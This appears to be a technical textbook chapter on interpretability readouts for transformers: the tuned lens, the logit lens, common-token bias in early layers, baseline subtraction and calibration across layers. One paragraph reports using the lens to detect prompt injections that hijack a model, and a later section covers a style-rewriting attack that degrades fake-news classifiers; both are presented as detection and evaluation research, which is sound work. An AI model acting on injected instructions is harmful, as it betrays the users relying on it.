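The tuned lens adds a trained correction at each layer and is meant to make the logit lens more reliable, especially at early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* introduced it in 2023, and it is still in use. For example, *What do your logits know?* trained a tuned lens for every model it studied, with the original settings. The correction makes early readings predict the model's output much better. It also ranks very common tokens such as "the" first at most positions in the early layers, and researchers disagree about whether this comes from the model or the lens.

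### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The average update that later layers add to the hidden state may be far from zero, and the model could come to depend on it. The logit lens leaves this average out, so Belrose and colleagues began by adding a fixed vector b_ℓ to the hidden state before applying the logit lens. The toy-model readout that added the average update from later layers worked the same way.

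A fixed vector can't undo a change of coordinates, though. Hidden states may also be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from layer to layer, as the lens's software documentation, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, puts it. The full lens therefore multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A_ℓ as well:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix and the offset together are called the translator for layer ℓ. In the toy model, a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns (−7, 1) back into (1, 7), undoing the 90-degree rotation that had put " Lyon" first.

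To train the translator for one layer:

1. Freeze the model, so that training changes only A_ℓ and b_ℓ. Start with a matrix that leaves vectors unchanged and an offset of zero, which makes the lens identical to the logit lens.
2. Run the model on ordinary text. At each position, save the hidden state h_ℓ and the model's final distribution p.
3. Compute the lens's distribution q_ℓ from h_ℓ, and then the divergence KL(p‖q_ℓ).
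4. Adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the average divergence. Belrose and colleagues used 250 such steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the token that came next in the text. If the model wrongly gives a comma a high probability, training pushes the lens towards the comma too. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't encourage the translator to learn things the model hasn't learned. But a translator can still use any information in h_ℓ that helps to predict the output, even if the model doesn't use it for that purpose. This may be why the lens tends to show the eventual output when researchers are looking for an intermediate concept.

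Each translator has far fewer parameters than a new unembedding matrix would. For the 48-layer GPT-2, A_ℓ has 2.56 million entries, while a new W_U for each layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembedding matrices also took longer to train and often gave worse predictions than translators. They could train a full set of translators in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

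### Results on models with up to 20 billion parameters

The main measure in the 2023 study was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a readout assigns to the correct next token. A readout that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B.

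*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens ranked the correct next token first in a 12-layer model:

| Reading taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Some of the early gain requires no information about the text. According to Gupta and colleagues, "the" makes up about 4–5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. On similar text, a readout that always predicted "the" would beat the logit lens at layer 1 but not reach the tuned lens's 9%.

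Belrose and colleagues also measured bias. They averaged each layer's distribution over many positions, did the same for the final distribution, and compared the two averages:

bias_ℓ = KL(p̄‖q̄_ℓ)

An unbiased lens gives every token the same average probability as the model does, but it can still be wrong at any single position. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, or roughly 2.8 to 3.5 in the natural-log units used so far. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure. The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens.

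Belrose and colleagues worry that bias makes later changes predictable. If a lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, then we can predict that its probability will rise by the last layer, whatever the text. A rational forecaster's beliefs shouldn't change in a predictable direction, so they argue that we can't interpret biased readings as beliefs that the model updates on new evidence. The objection is weaker if we treat the logit lens as a partial total of the final score, since nobody expects a partial total to be unbiased.

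The researchers also tested whether the lens relies on the same parts of the hidden state as the model. They searched for the direction whose erasure changed the lens's output most, where erasing a direction means setting the hidden state's component along it to its average value. They then looked for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they erased each direction from the model's own hidden states and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Some correlation is expected, because a direction along which hidden states vary a lot would affect almost any readout.

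In another experiment, on Pythia-160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from a different text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's distribution and the final distribution. The changes agreed more at later layers than at earlier ones, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. But all these experiments change the hidden state, so they can't test b_ℓ, which doesn't depend on it.

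A tuned lens doesn't need retraining for every version of a model. The researchers applied translators trained on LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and compared them with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the LLaMA translators diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than the Vicuna translators did. On assistant conversations, the researchers found no significant difference.

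They also used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack its behavior. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the log-probability of every answer at every layer of Pythia-12B, then flagged questions with unusual trajectories. This worked almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most. But a simpler detector that looked only at the hidden state in the middle layer did about as well overall, so this use doesn't require decoding tokens.

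### Linear shortcuts

In the same month, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a close relative of the tuned lens. Instead of matching the final distribution, they predicted the last hidden state itself, choosing the matrix A that minimizes

Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_L‖²

over a set of examples. This is ordinary linear regression without an offset term. They fitted it on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, using one random position from each, and then applied the model's usual output formula to A h_ℓ.

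They measured how often the resulting top token was also the model's final top token. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the matrix raised this rate by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to layer 44. On BERT, they also checked by hand whether the top five tokens were grammatically possible in 50 sentences. With the matrix, 85.4% of the tokens were, compared with 52.8% without it.

Linear regression and the tuned lens penalize different errors. If a translated hidden state is off by 3 in a direction that W_U ignores, the regression's squared error is 9, but the tuned lens's loss barely changes because the error affects the output only through normalization. The regression is therefore better suited to estimating the final hidden state, and the tuned lens to estimating the final output distribution.

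A readout without an offset can still favor the same tokens on every prompt. Belrose and colleagues point out that a hidden state may have a large component that hardly varies between inputs, and that a trained readout can use this component in place of an offset. For example, if one entry of the hidden state is always about 50, the matrix can multiply that entry by a column of weights to produce any fixed vector.

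### Why common tokens come first in early layers

Gupta and colleagues ranked the tokens in four models' vocabularies by frequency in English Wikipedia. They gave the models passages cut off at random points and recorded the tuned lens's top token at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in the vocabulary, compared with about 33% at the output. Nearly 80% of these first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B showed similar patterns.

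Some researchers conclude that models begin with statistical guesses. The first layers have gathered little context, so a common token is the most likely to be correct, and later layers replace it with one that fits the text.

With the logit lens, by contrast, most of the top tokens at the same layers fall outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early layers. This is plausible because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the 1,000 most common, so meaningless scores would usually rank one of them first. But both lenses apply the same W_U to the same hidden states, so the switch from rare to common tokens comes entirely from the tuned lens's trained translator.

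*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines what the translator does in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In layers 0–33, roughly the first third of the model, the directions that the logit lens and the tuned lens use for the same token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the translator's matrix left vectors nearly unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the learned offset, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readings fell to nearly zero. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came from the offset, which is the same for every prompt. They describe this as "ignoring the input."

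However, a matrix can stay close to its starting point because training barely changed it. Belrose and colleagues' training method starts from a matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. If Gurnee and colleagues did the same, longer training might have extracted more from those layers.

A fixed offset favors common tokens because of what the training rewards. If a lens can get nothing useful from the hidden state, it has to give the same distribution every time, and the one with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the model's final distributions. Suppose that a model meets three contexts equally often:

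| Final distribution | " the" | " Paris" | " tea" | " green" | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Context 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Context 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A lens that always outputs the model's average distribution ranks " the" first every time, even though the model never does. This lens is unbiased by Belrose and colleagues' definition, because it gives each token the same average probability as the model. A lens can therefore be unbiased in that sense and still fill a list of top guesses with common tokens.

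### What Gupta's controls rule out

Gupta and colleagues anticipate the objection that common tokens might be an artifact of the lens and offer two experiments and an argument against it.

The first experiment compared the average probabilities that the two lenses and the final layer assigned to each token in Pythia-6.9B. In early layers, the tuned lens gave each token about the same average probability as the final layer did, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. The tuned lens therefore does not inflate the average probability of common tokens. But the lens in the example above would also pass this test, even though it uses no information from the hidden state.

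Training pushes lenses towards passing it. Imagine a readout with a separate trainable offset c_v for each token's logit. The slope of the average loss with respect to c_v is

q̄_v − p̄_v

which is zero only when the token's average probability under the lens equals its average under the model. The tuned lens has fewer trainable offsets than there are tokens, so the match is only approximate. Still, a good match mostly shows that training worked, not where the preference for common tokens came from.

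In the other experiment, they retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. This gave "the" about as much influence on training as a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. But "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, far ahead of other tokens with similar influence. So the large number of updates for "the" doesn't explain why it ranks first so often.

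However, this control changed only one token, and the other nine of the ten most common tokens kept their full influence. If common tokens have similar rows in W_U, an offset that raises "of", "and" and "in" will also raise "the". There is evidence of such a shared direction in GPT-2 and BERT, though not specifically in Pythia. A stronger control would reduce the influence of all common tokens together. An even better test would be to train a lens that has only an offset and no access to the hidden state, then check how much of the pattern remains.

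Every layer's translator has the same training loss, yet common tokens dominate only in early layers. This is evidence against the loss favouring common tokens equally at every layer. But we would expect common tokens to fade with depth even if the early preference came entirely from the offset, because a lens relies on averages only where it can't extract anything better.

The best evidence against a purely fixed guess in Pythia may be that about 20% of the common tokens ranked first at layer 1 in the study were also the model's final choice. A lens that always ranked the same token first would match the output only as often as the model chose that token. That token would have to make up 20% of the model's choices, which is unlikely when the ten most common tokens together make up 33%. The first-layer readings therefore probably depend on the text, perhaps because "the" is a good guess after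 "in" and a bad one after "a". What Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude may not hold for Pythia.

Even so, the results support a narrower claim than the one Gupta and colleagues make. When a simple trained readout predicts the output from the first layer, its top prediction is often a common token. The results don't show that the model itself makes this prediction at the first layer or that later layers refine it. Belrose and colleagues introduced the offset to stand in for what the later layers add on average, so part of the bias towards common tokens could come from those layers. Gupta and colleagues' activation-patching experiments concern multiple-choice tasks and don't test this.

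### Fixed offsets in the model itself

Some models have a fixed offset of their own, and it affects the plain logit lens too. LayerNorm ends by adding a learned vector β, so the logits are

z = W_U (γ ⊙ ĥ) + W_U β

where ĥ is the hidden state once LayerNorm has centered and scaled it, and γ holds the learned weights. The last term doesn't depend on the prompt. It gives each token a constant bonus or penalty, which the logit lens applies at every layer.

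Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that this bonus closely follows word frequency. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two was 0.78. They also removed β and measured the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the real frequencies of tokens in its training text:

| GPT-2 size | Divergence with β | Divergence without β | Perplexity with β | Perplexity without β |
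|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The smallest model, GPT-2 small, depends heavily on the constant term β to make common tokens likely, while the largest, GPT-2 XL, barely depends on it. β could therefore account for most of a preference for common tokens at a middle layer of GPT-2 small, but this explanation is much weaker for GPT-2 XL.

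Kobayashi and colleagues also looked for the frequency direction in BERT's hidden states before the model adds β. In BERT base, the average absolute cosine similarity between the hidden state and β was 0.08, so the hidden states contained little of this frequency preference, and the output stage added it.

RMSNorm has no β. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 both use RMSNorm. Gupta and colleagues found common tokens in the early layers of Llama3-8B too, so β can't fully explain them.

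Removing β doesn't make a comparison neutral, however, because hidden states can also have a component that is similar on every prompt. If that component is closer to the " dog" row of W_U than to the " cat" row, it favors " dog" whatever the input.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* found a clear case of this bias in GLM-5.2, a 78-layer language model that receives pictures through a small trained adapter. On pictures of cats without any dogs, the logit lens scored " dog" above " cat" on the patches showing the cat until about layer 45. A researcher who had looked only at pictures of dogs could have mistaken this constant preference for recognition.

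The study therefore used a corrected measure, the rate at which " dog" won on the dog in six dog pictures minus the rate at which it won on the cat in six cat pictures. On this measure, the logit lens's score was low and unstable before about layer 50, falling to zero near layer 25 and again around layers 41–43.

### Subtracting a baseline

The same kind of correction works on the scores themselves. For each candidate token a at layer ℓ, compute

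corrected score = z_a on this prompt − average z_a on unrelated prompts

with both readings taken at the same layer. Here are made-up logits for layer 15 on the prompt "The capital of France is":

| Token | Logit on this prompt | Average on unrelated prompts | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| " Paris" | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| " Parisian" | 2.0 | −3.5 | 5.5 |

The raw scores favor " the" over " Paris" by 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, but on unrelated prompts " the" leads by 4.5, or about 90 to 1. The France prompt has improved the odds of " Paris" relative to " the" by a factor of about 33, so the corrected scores put " Paris" ahead by 3.5. Both comparisons are accurate, because " the" is still the more likely token according to this layer's reading, even though the prompt has raised " Paris" much more.

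Subtracting the baseline removes W_U β exactly, because that term is the same on every prompt. It removes the tuned lens's offset b_ℓ only approximately, because the lens adds b_ℓ before normalization, which can scale it differently on each prompt. Suppose b_ℓ contributes 10 to the score of " the" before normalization divides by the vector's root mean square. If the root mean square is 5 on the unrelated prompts and 10 on the prompt of interest, the offset contributes 2 to the baseline and 1 to the reading, so the subtraction removes 1 too much.

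The choice of unrelated prompts also determines what the corrected score means. Random text removes a general preference for common tokens. Prompts about other countries' capitals would also remove the evidence that a city comes next, leaving only what distinguishes France from the other countries.

A baseline that takes less compute uses a single prompt with no real content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed it for GPT-3's final outputs in *Calibrate Before Use*, after finding that GPT-3 favored common words as answers. On a test that sorts texts into 14 equally frequent categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". To measure this bias on each task, they kept the prompt's instructions and examples but replaced the text to classify with "N/A". In one sentiment task, GPT-3 assigned "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, whereas a neutral model would assign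 50%.

They then divided each answer's probability by its probability on the empty input, much as Holtzman and colleagues did for rare spellings, and rescaled the results to sum to one. With the 61.8% baseline, a review with a 60% probability of being positive under GPT-3 falls to about 48%, so the answer changes to negative.

The improvement varied greatly between tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3's accuracy on the 14 categories rose from 22.0% to 59.7%, but on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it stayed at 57.8%. On sentiment with eight examples, it fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%. The improvement also depended on the choice of empty input. In one sentiment test, using "the" as the empty input raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while using "the man." raised it to 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs to reduce this dependence.

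An input that looks empty can still bias the model towards an answer. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (2023), the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the model favors "entailment", perhaps because the two texts are identical. Subtracting this baseline would penalize "entailment" on every real example. An average over many ordinary prompts is less likely to have this problem, though it takes more runs of the model. Repeating the analysis with a second set of baseline prompts is an easy way to check whether a reversal depends on the first set.

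### When to use the raw score

The frequency of a token is real evidence about what comes next, so a good prediction should take it into account. Using log-probabilities, the corrected score is approximately

ln P(a | prompt) − ln P(a)

where P(a) is the token's typical probability. This measures how much the prompt has changed the token's chances, not how likely the token is. In the example, " Parisian" has the highest corrected score because it is related to France and usually very unlikely. But its raw logit is 3 below that of " Paris", so this layer's reading makes it about 20 times less likely to come next.

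The raw score is therefore the right one for determining what the model would output if it stopped at layer 15, or how close layer 15's distribution is to the final one. Correcting the middle layer but not the last would make their scores differ even if their distributions were identical. The perplexities for GPT-2 small show how much removing frequency information can worsen a prediction.

The corrected score is useful for measuring what the prompt contributes, such as whether the word "France" has already raised the score of " Paris" relative to other cities. It works best on a short list of candidates chosen in advance. Sorting the whole vocabulary by corrected score tends to put obscure tokens near the top, because a token with a very low baseline can gain several points and still have almost no chance of being the output.

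Some experiments need no separate baseline. For example, a researcher can measure the logit difference between " Paris" and " Rome" on a prompt about France, then subtract the same difference measured on a matching prompt about Italy. The subtraction cancels any constant preference for one city's name.

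## Calibration at intermediate layers

Suppose a readout at layer 20 gives the answer "B" a probability of 0.9. We can compare that number with the probability the model gives "B" after its last layer, or we can collect many questions on which layer 20's top answer has a probability of about 0.9 and count how often that answer is right. A readout has good output calibration if its probabilities are close to the model's final ones, and good correctness calibration if they match how often its answers are right. A tuned lens is trained for output calibration, but in papers "calibration" on its own usually means correctness calibration.

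### One kind without the other

Suppose a model answers four-option questions with an average confidence of 0.95 but gets only 60% of them right. A lens that reproduced the model's final distribution exactly at layer 20 would have perfect output calibration, but it would also reproduce the 0.35 gap between confidence and accuracy.

Suppose a readout at layer 3 gives each of the four letters a probability of 0.25 on every question. If each letter is the right answer equally often, any choice is right 25% of the time, so the readout has perfect correctness calibration. But if the model's final probabilities are 0.91 for one letter and 0.03 for each of the others, the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.98, so the readout's output calibration is poor.

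A readout can also be well calibrated for correctness without being informative. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) point out in *MICE for CATs* that a system with 70% accuracy would be perfectly calibrated if it attached a confidence of 0.7 to every output, but its confidence would never help anyone tell a right output from a wrong one.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure correctness calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE:

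1. For each question, record the readout's top answer, its confidence (the probability of that answer) and whether the answer is right.
2. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–0.1, 0.1–0.2 and so on.
3. In each bin, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

As a formula,

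ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |acc_m − conf_m|

where bin m holds n_m of the N answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 fall in a bin with a confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50. ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The maximum calibration error, MCE, is the largest difference in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

Neither measure shows whether confidence is too high or too low. Researchers use AUC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here, AUC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The system that always reports 0.7 has an ECE of zero but an AUC of only 0.5.

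### Closing a gap with a temperature

Suppose a readout gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on every two-option question but is right only 60% of the time. All the answers fall in one bin, so ECE is 0.3. The logit difference between the two options is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20, whereas a confidence of 0.6 corresponds to ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Dividing every logit difference by about 5.4 therefore lowers the confidence to about 0.6, which matches the accuracy. The answers stay the same because the division doesn't change which option has the higher logit.

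Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. T is fitted on a set of questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

The corrections that real models need can be large. For the model Gemma 3 12B, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found a best temperature of 3.3 on a set of 40,000 two-option questions, which turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.66. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, report that a fitted temperature cut the ECE of a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 1.5%. (Post-training is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.)

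Temperature changes how extreme the confidences are much more than how they rank. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tests models on yes-or-no questions about causes, changing the temperature shifted ECE but left AUC nearly the same. A temperature also suits only the data it was fitted to, so *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that proper calibration requires a separate temperature for each dataset.

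The scale of the logits can differ from layer to layer, and the logit lens does not correct for this. These differences can change a middle layer's expected calibration error (ECE) without changing its answers or the order of its confidences.

### A rise and fall near the top of the stack

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to measure accuracy, ECE and MCE after every layer of four open models. Their main test was MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They took these measurements at the end of each prompt, where the model has to answer with a letter.

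In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy stays near 25%, or chance, until layer 22. It then climbs and levels off at about layer 26. ECE and MCE rise over layers 25 to 28 and fall from there to the last layer, number 31, while accuracy barely changes. The other three models show a similar rise and fall:

| Model | Accuracy starts to climb | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
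|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 15 | Layer 17 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 16 or 17 | Layer 24 | Layers 24–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | Layer 24 | Layer 27 | Layers 25–27 | Layers 28–31 |

Joshi and colleagues call the fall a "confidence correction phase". In their account, the model settles on an answer, becomes overconfident in it, and then adjusts its confidence in the last few layers.

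The pattern was clearest on MMLU. On tests of grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and truthfulness (TruthfulQA), Phi-2's accuracy kept rising gradually through the upper layers, so better calibration could have come from better answers. On TruthfulQA, the model's confidence was too low instead of too high.

They also looked for a direction in Phi-2's hidden states that controls calibration. They took the updates of the last three layers, scaled each to length one, and averaged them:

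c = (u_29 + u_30 + u_31) / 3, where u_i = (h_i − h_(i−1)) / ‖h_i − h_(i−1)‖

Adding a small multiple of c to the hidden state lowered ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. But the same approach gave no consistent improvement on the other three models.

### Overconfidence or a misread scale?

The logit lens gives, by definition, what Phi-2 would output if it stopped at layer 28, and that output would be overconfident. Joshi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model itself is overconfident at layer 28 and then corrects this. But no part of the model turns the hidden state at layer 28 into probabilities, so the lens may be applying the wrong scale to that layer.

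The table gives some support to the second explanation. In all four models, calibration error peaks around layer 27 or 28, while accuracy levels off anywhere from layer 17 to layer 27. In Llama-3-8B, the error starts to rise eight layers after accuracy levels off. If settling on an answer caused the overconfidence, we would expect the peak to come earlier in models that settle earlier. Because the peak stays near the top, the cause may be a general property of those layers, such as the size of what they add to the hidden state. But the table covers only four models, all with 32 layers.

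Fitting a separate temperature at each layer would be a better test. Suppose that a model faces two-option questions, half of them easy (88% right) and half hard (62% right). Here are two ways in which layer 28 could be overconfident:

| | Logit difference on easy questions | Logit difference on hard questions | ECE | ECE after fitting T | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.67 |
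| No sense of difficulty | 4 | 4 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the layer is more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, and halving its logits makes its confidence match its accuracy on both, so ECE falls to zero. In the bottom row, the layer is equally confident on every question. A temperature of about 3.6 lowers that confidence to 0.75, the average accuracy, so ECE again falls to zero.

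The experiment therefore has to track AUC as well as ECE. If a temperature removes the peak in ECE at layer 28 and AUC there is already as high as at the last layer, then the last layers only rescale the logits. If AUC rises between layers 28 and 31, the last layers add information about which answers are doubtful, which would be a more interesting correction than rescaling. The experiment should fit the temperature on different questions from those used to measure ECE.

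Repeating the study with a tuned lens would also help. A tuned lens is trained to match the final layer's distribution, so its readings will tend to share that layer's calibration. If the peak disappeared, that would show only that a fixed linear correction can remove it. A peak that survived would be good evidence that the information needed for the right confidence isn't yet available at layer 28, at least to a simple readout.

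The calibration direction can't settle the question, because it would probably work on either account. It is an average of what the last three layers add, so adding it to an earlier hidden state supplies part of their contribution in advance, much like the fixed offset in a tuned lens. The effect could also have a simpler cause, since adding almost any vector lengthens the hidden state, so normalization shrinks the logits. In an overconfident layer, that alone would lower ECE. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the direction.

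### Entropy neurons

At least one mechanism in the last layer changes confidence while barely affecting the order of the tokens. A neuron here is one entry in the middle of an MLP, and it adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the hidden state. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few last-layer neurons, which earlier work had named entropy neurons, whose vectors are unusually long but have almost no direct effect on the logits.

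These neurons write into directions that W_U maps to almost zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional hidden states. A large vector in these directions therefore affects the logits only through the final normalization, which shrinks them all together. With only two tokens, halving logits of 4 and 2 lowers the top token's probability from 0.88 to 0.73.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting one neuron to its average value and measuring how much the model's prediction loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization's scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

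They also gave GPT-2 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. The model becomes very confident during the copy, since it only has to repeat what it has seen. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average value in the original passage, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. So the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence on repeated text. On ordinary text, the same neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong.

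Entropy neurons also appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B. Stolfo and colleagues describe a separate group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. One of these in Pythia-410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur.

A logit lens reading before the last layer leaves out the effect of that layer's entropy neurons, so we should expect it to be more confident than the output. This explains part of the late fall in confidence, but not why the fall starts at layer 28, since the study covers only neurons in the last layer.

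Joshi and colleagues tried to test the role of these ignored directions by removing the least influential 5%, 10% or 15% of directions from W_U. Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration error fluctuated without a clear trend. But this edit leaves the mechanism intact, because the entropy neurons lengthen the hidden state and normalization rescales it before W_U is applied, so the logits still shrink. A proper test would remove those directions from the hidden state before normalization.

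### Other tasks and other languages

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* looked for the same rise and fall in calibration error in models that judge whether a news article is real or fake, and found it in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. How far the error fell after its peak depended on the dataset. On LUN, Llama-3-8B ended with an accuracy of 0.869 and an ECE of 0.016. On the harder GossipCop, the three models ended with ECEs between 0.173 and 0.289.

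The study then rewrote the test articles, giving fake news the style of CNN or The New York Times and real news the style of a tabloid. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. Under the strongest version of the attack, every combination did worse than random guessing. In a separate comparison, rewriting articles in an objective or neutral tone changed ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while a sensational or emotional tone raised it by 0.22 to 0.40.

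For Llama-3-8B on LUN, the figures imply that average confidence at the last layer fell from about 0.87 to at most 0.82 under attack, while accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49. So the last layers may lower confidence by an amount that suits ordinary articles, but they don't lower it much further when the answers are wrong. We would expect this from a change of scale, but not if these layers detected and corrected errors. The study notes that it can't rule out the alternative that sensational rewrites might harm the models on any task. Asking the models about the topic of the same articles would test this.

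The study's two definitions of confidence mostly agree, but they can differ enough to matter when ECE is small. These are the final-layer results on the original LUN articles:

| Model | ECE, full vocabulary | ECE, restricted to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.048 | 0.101 |

Restricting the probabilities to A and B can only raise the confidence in an answer, which makes ECE worse if the model is overconfident. For example, if A has 0.80, B has 0.10 and all other tokens share 0.10, the confidence in A rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

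The choice matters more at early layers. In the fake-news study, accuracy over the full vocabulary is near zero until about layer 22 of 32, because the top token usually isn't a letter. Joshi and colleagues also define confidence over the full vocabulary, but their early accuracy is 25%, which is what one gets by choosing among only the four letters. An appendix describes that procedure. The fake-news study presents its full-vocabulary measure as matching theirs, so the two sets of curves are probably less comparable than they look.

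Late layers don't always improve calibration. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in many languages. At the last layer, LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English but an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages. For most of those languages, calibration was best somewhere from layer 24 onwards, then worsened towards the output. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialize in English.

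For English, they report that calibration improves steadily up to the last layer. This seems to conflict with the rise and fall described above for Llama-3-8B, even though both studies use versions of MMLU. Their method differs in two ways that could explain this. Their readout formula omits the final normalization, and they measure the probability each layer gives to the model's final answer rather than to that layer's own top answer. If the same model shows a peak under one readout but not another, the peak depends at least partly on the readout.

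The method also makes it easier for a middle layer to look well calibrated. Accuracy is the same at every layer because the method always scores the final layer's answer. Suppose accuracy is 0.45 and average confidence in that answer rises from near zero to 0.7 across the layers. Average confidence must pass 0.45 around some layer, and ECE can be low there even if that layer's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUC by layer would be a useful check here too.

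Luo and colleagues found another case in which confidence becomes less reliable in the later layers. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. On questions where both versions chose the same answer, their distributions over the answer letters were similar through the layers, but the post-trained version ended up with inflated confidence.

### Right and wrong answers follow similar paths

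*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) examines whether a model's uncertainty is visible in how its answer develops across layers. It applies the tuned lens to five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets, keeping only the probabilities of the answer labels. It treats wrong answers as uncertain and right ones as certain, which is a rough proxy because a model can be confidently wrong.

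The average probability of the final answer jumped at about the same layers in both groups, but ended up somewhat lower for wrong answers. The study describes a sharp rise that then holds, and mentions no late fall in confidence like the one in the logit lens studies. Llama-3-8B is in both this study and the one on MMLU, so the difference is consistent with the idea that the logit lens gets the scale wrong. However, the study didn't compute calibration error, and an average curve could hide a small peak.

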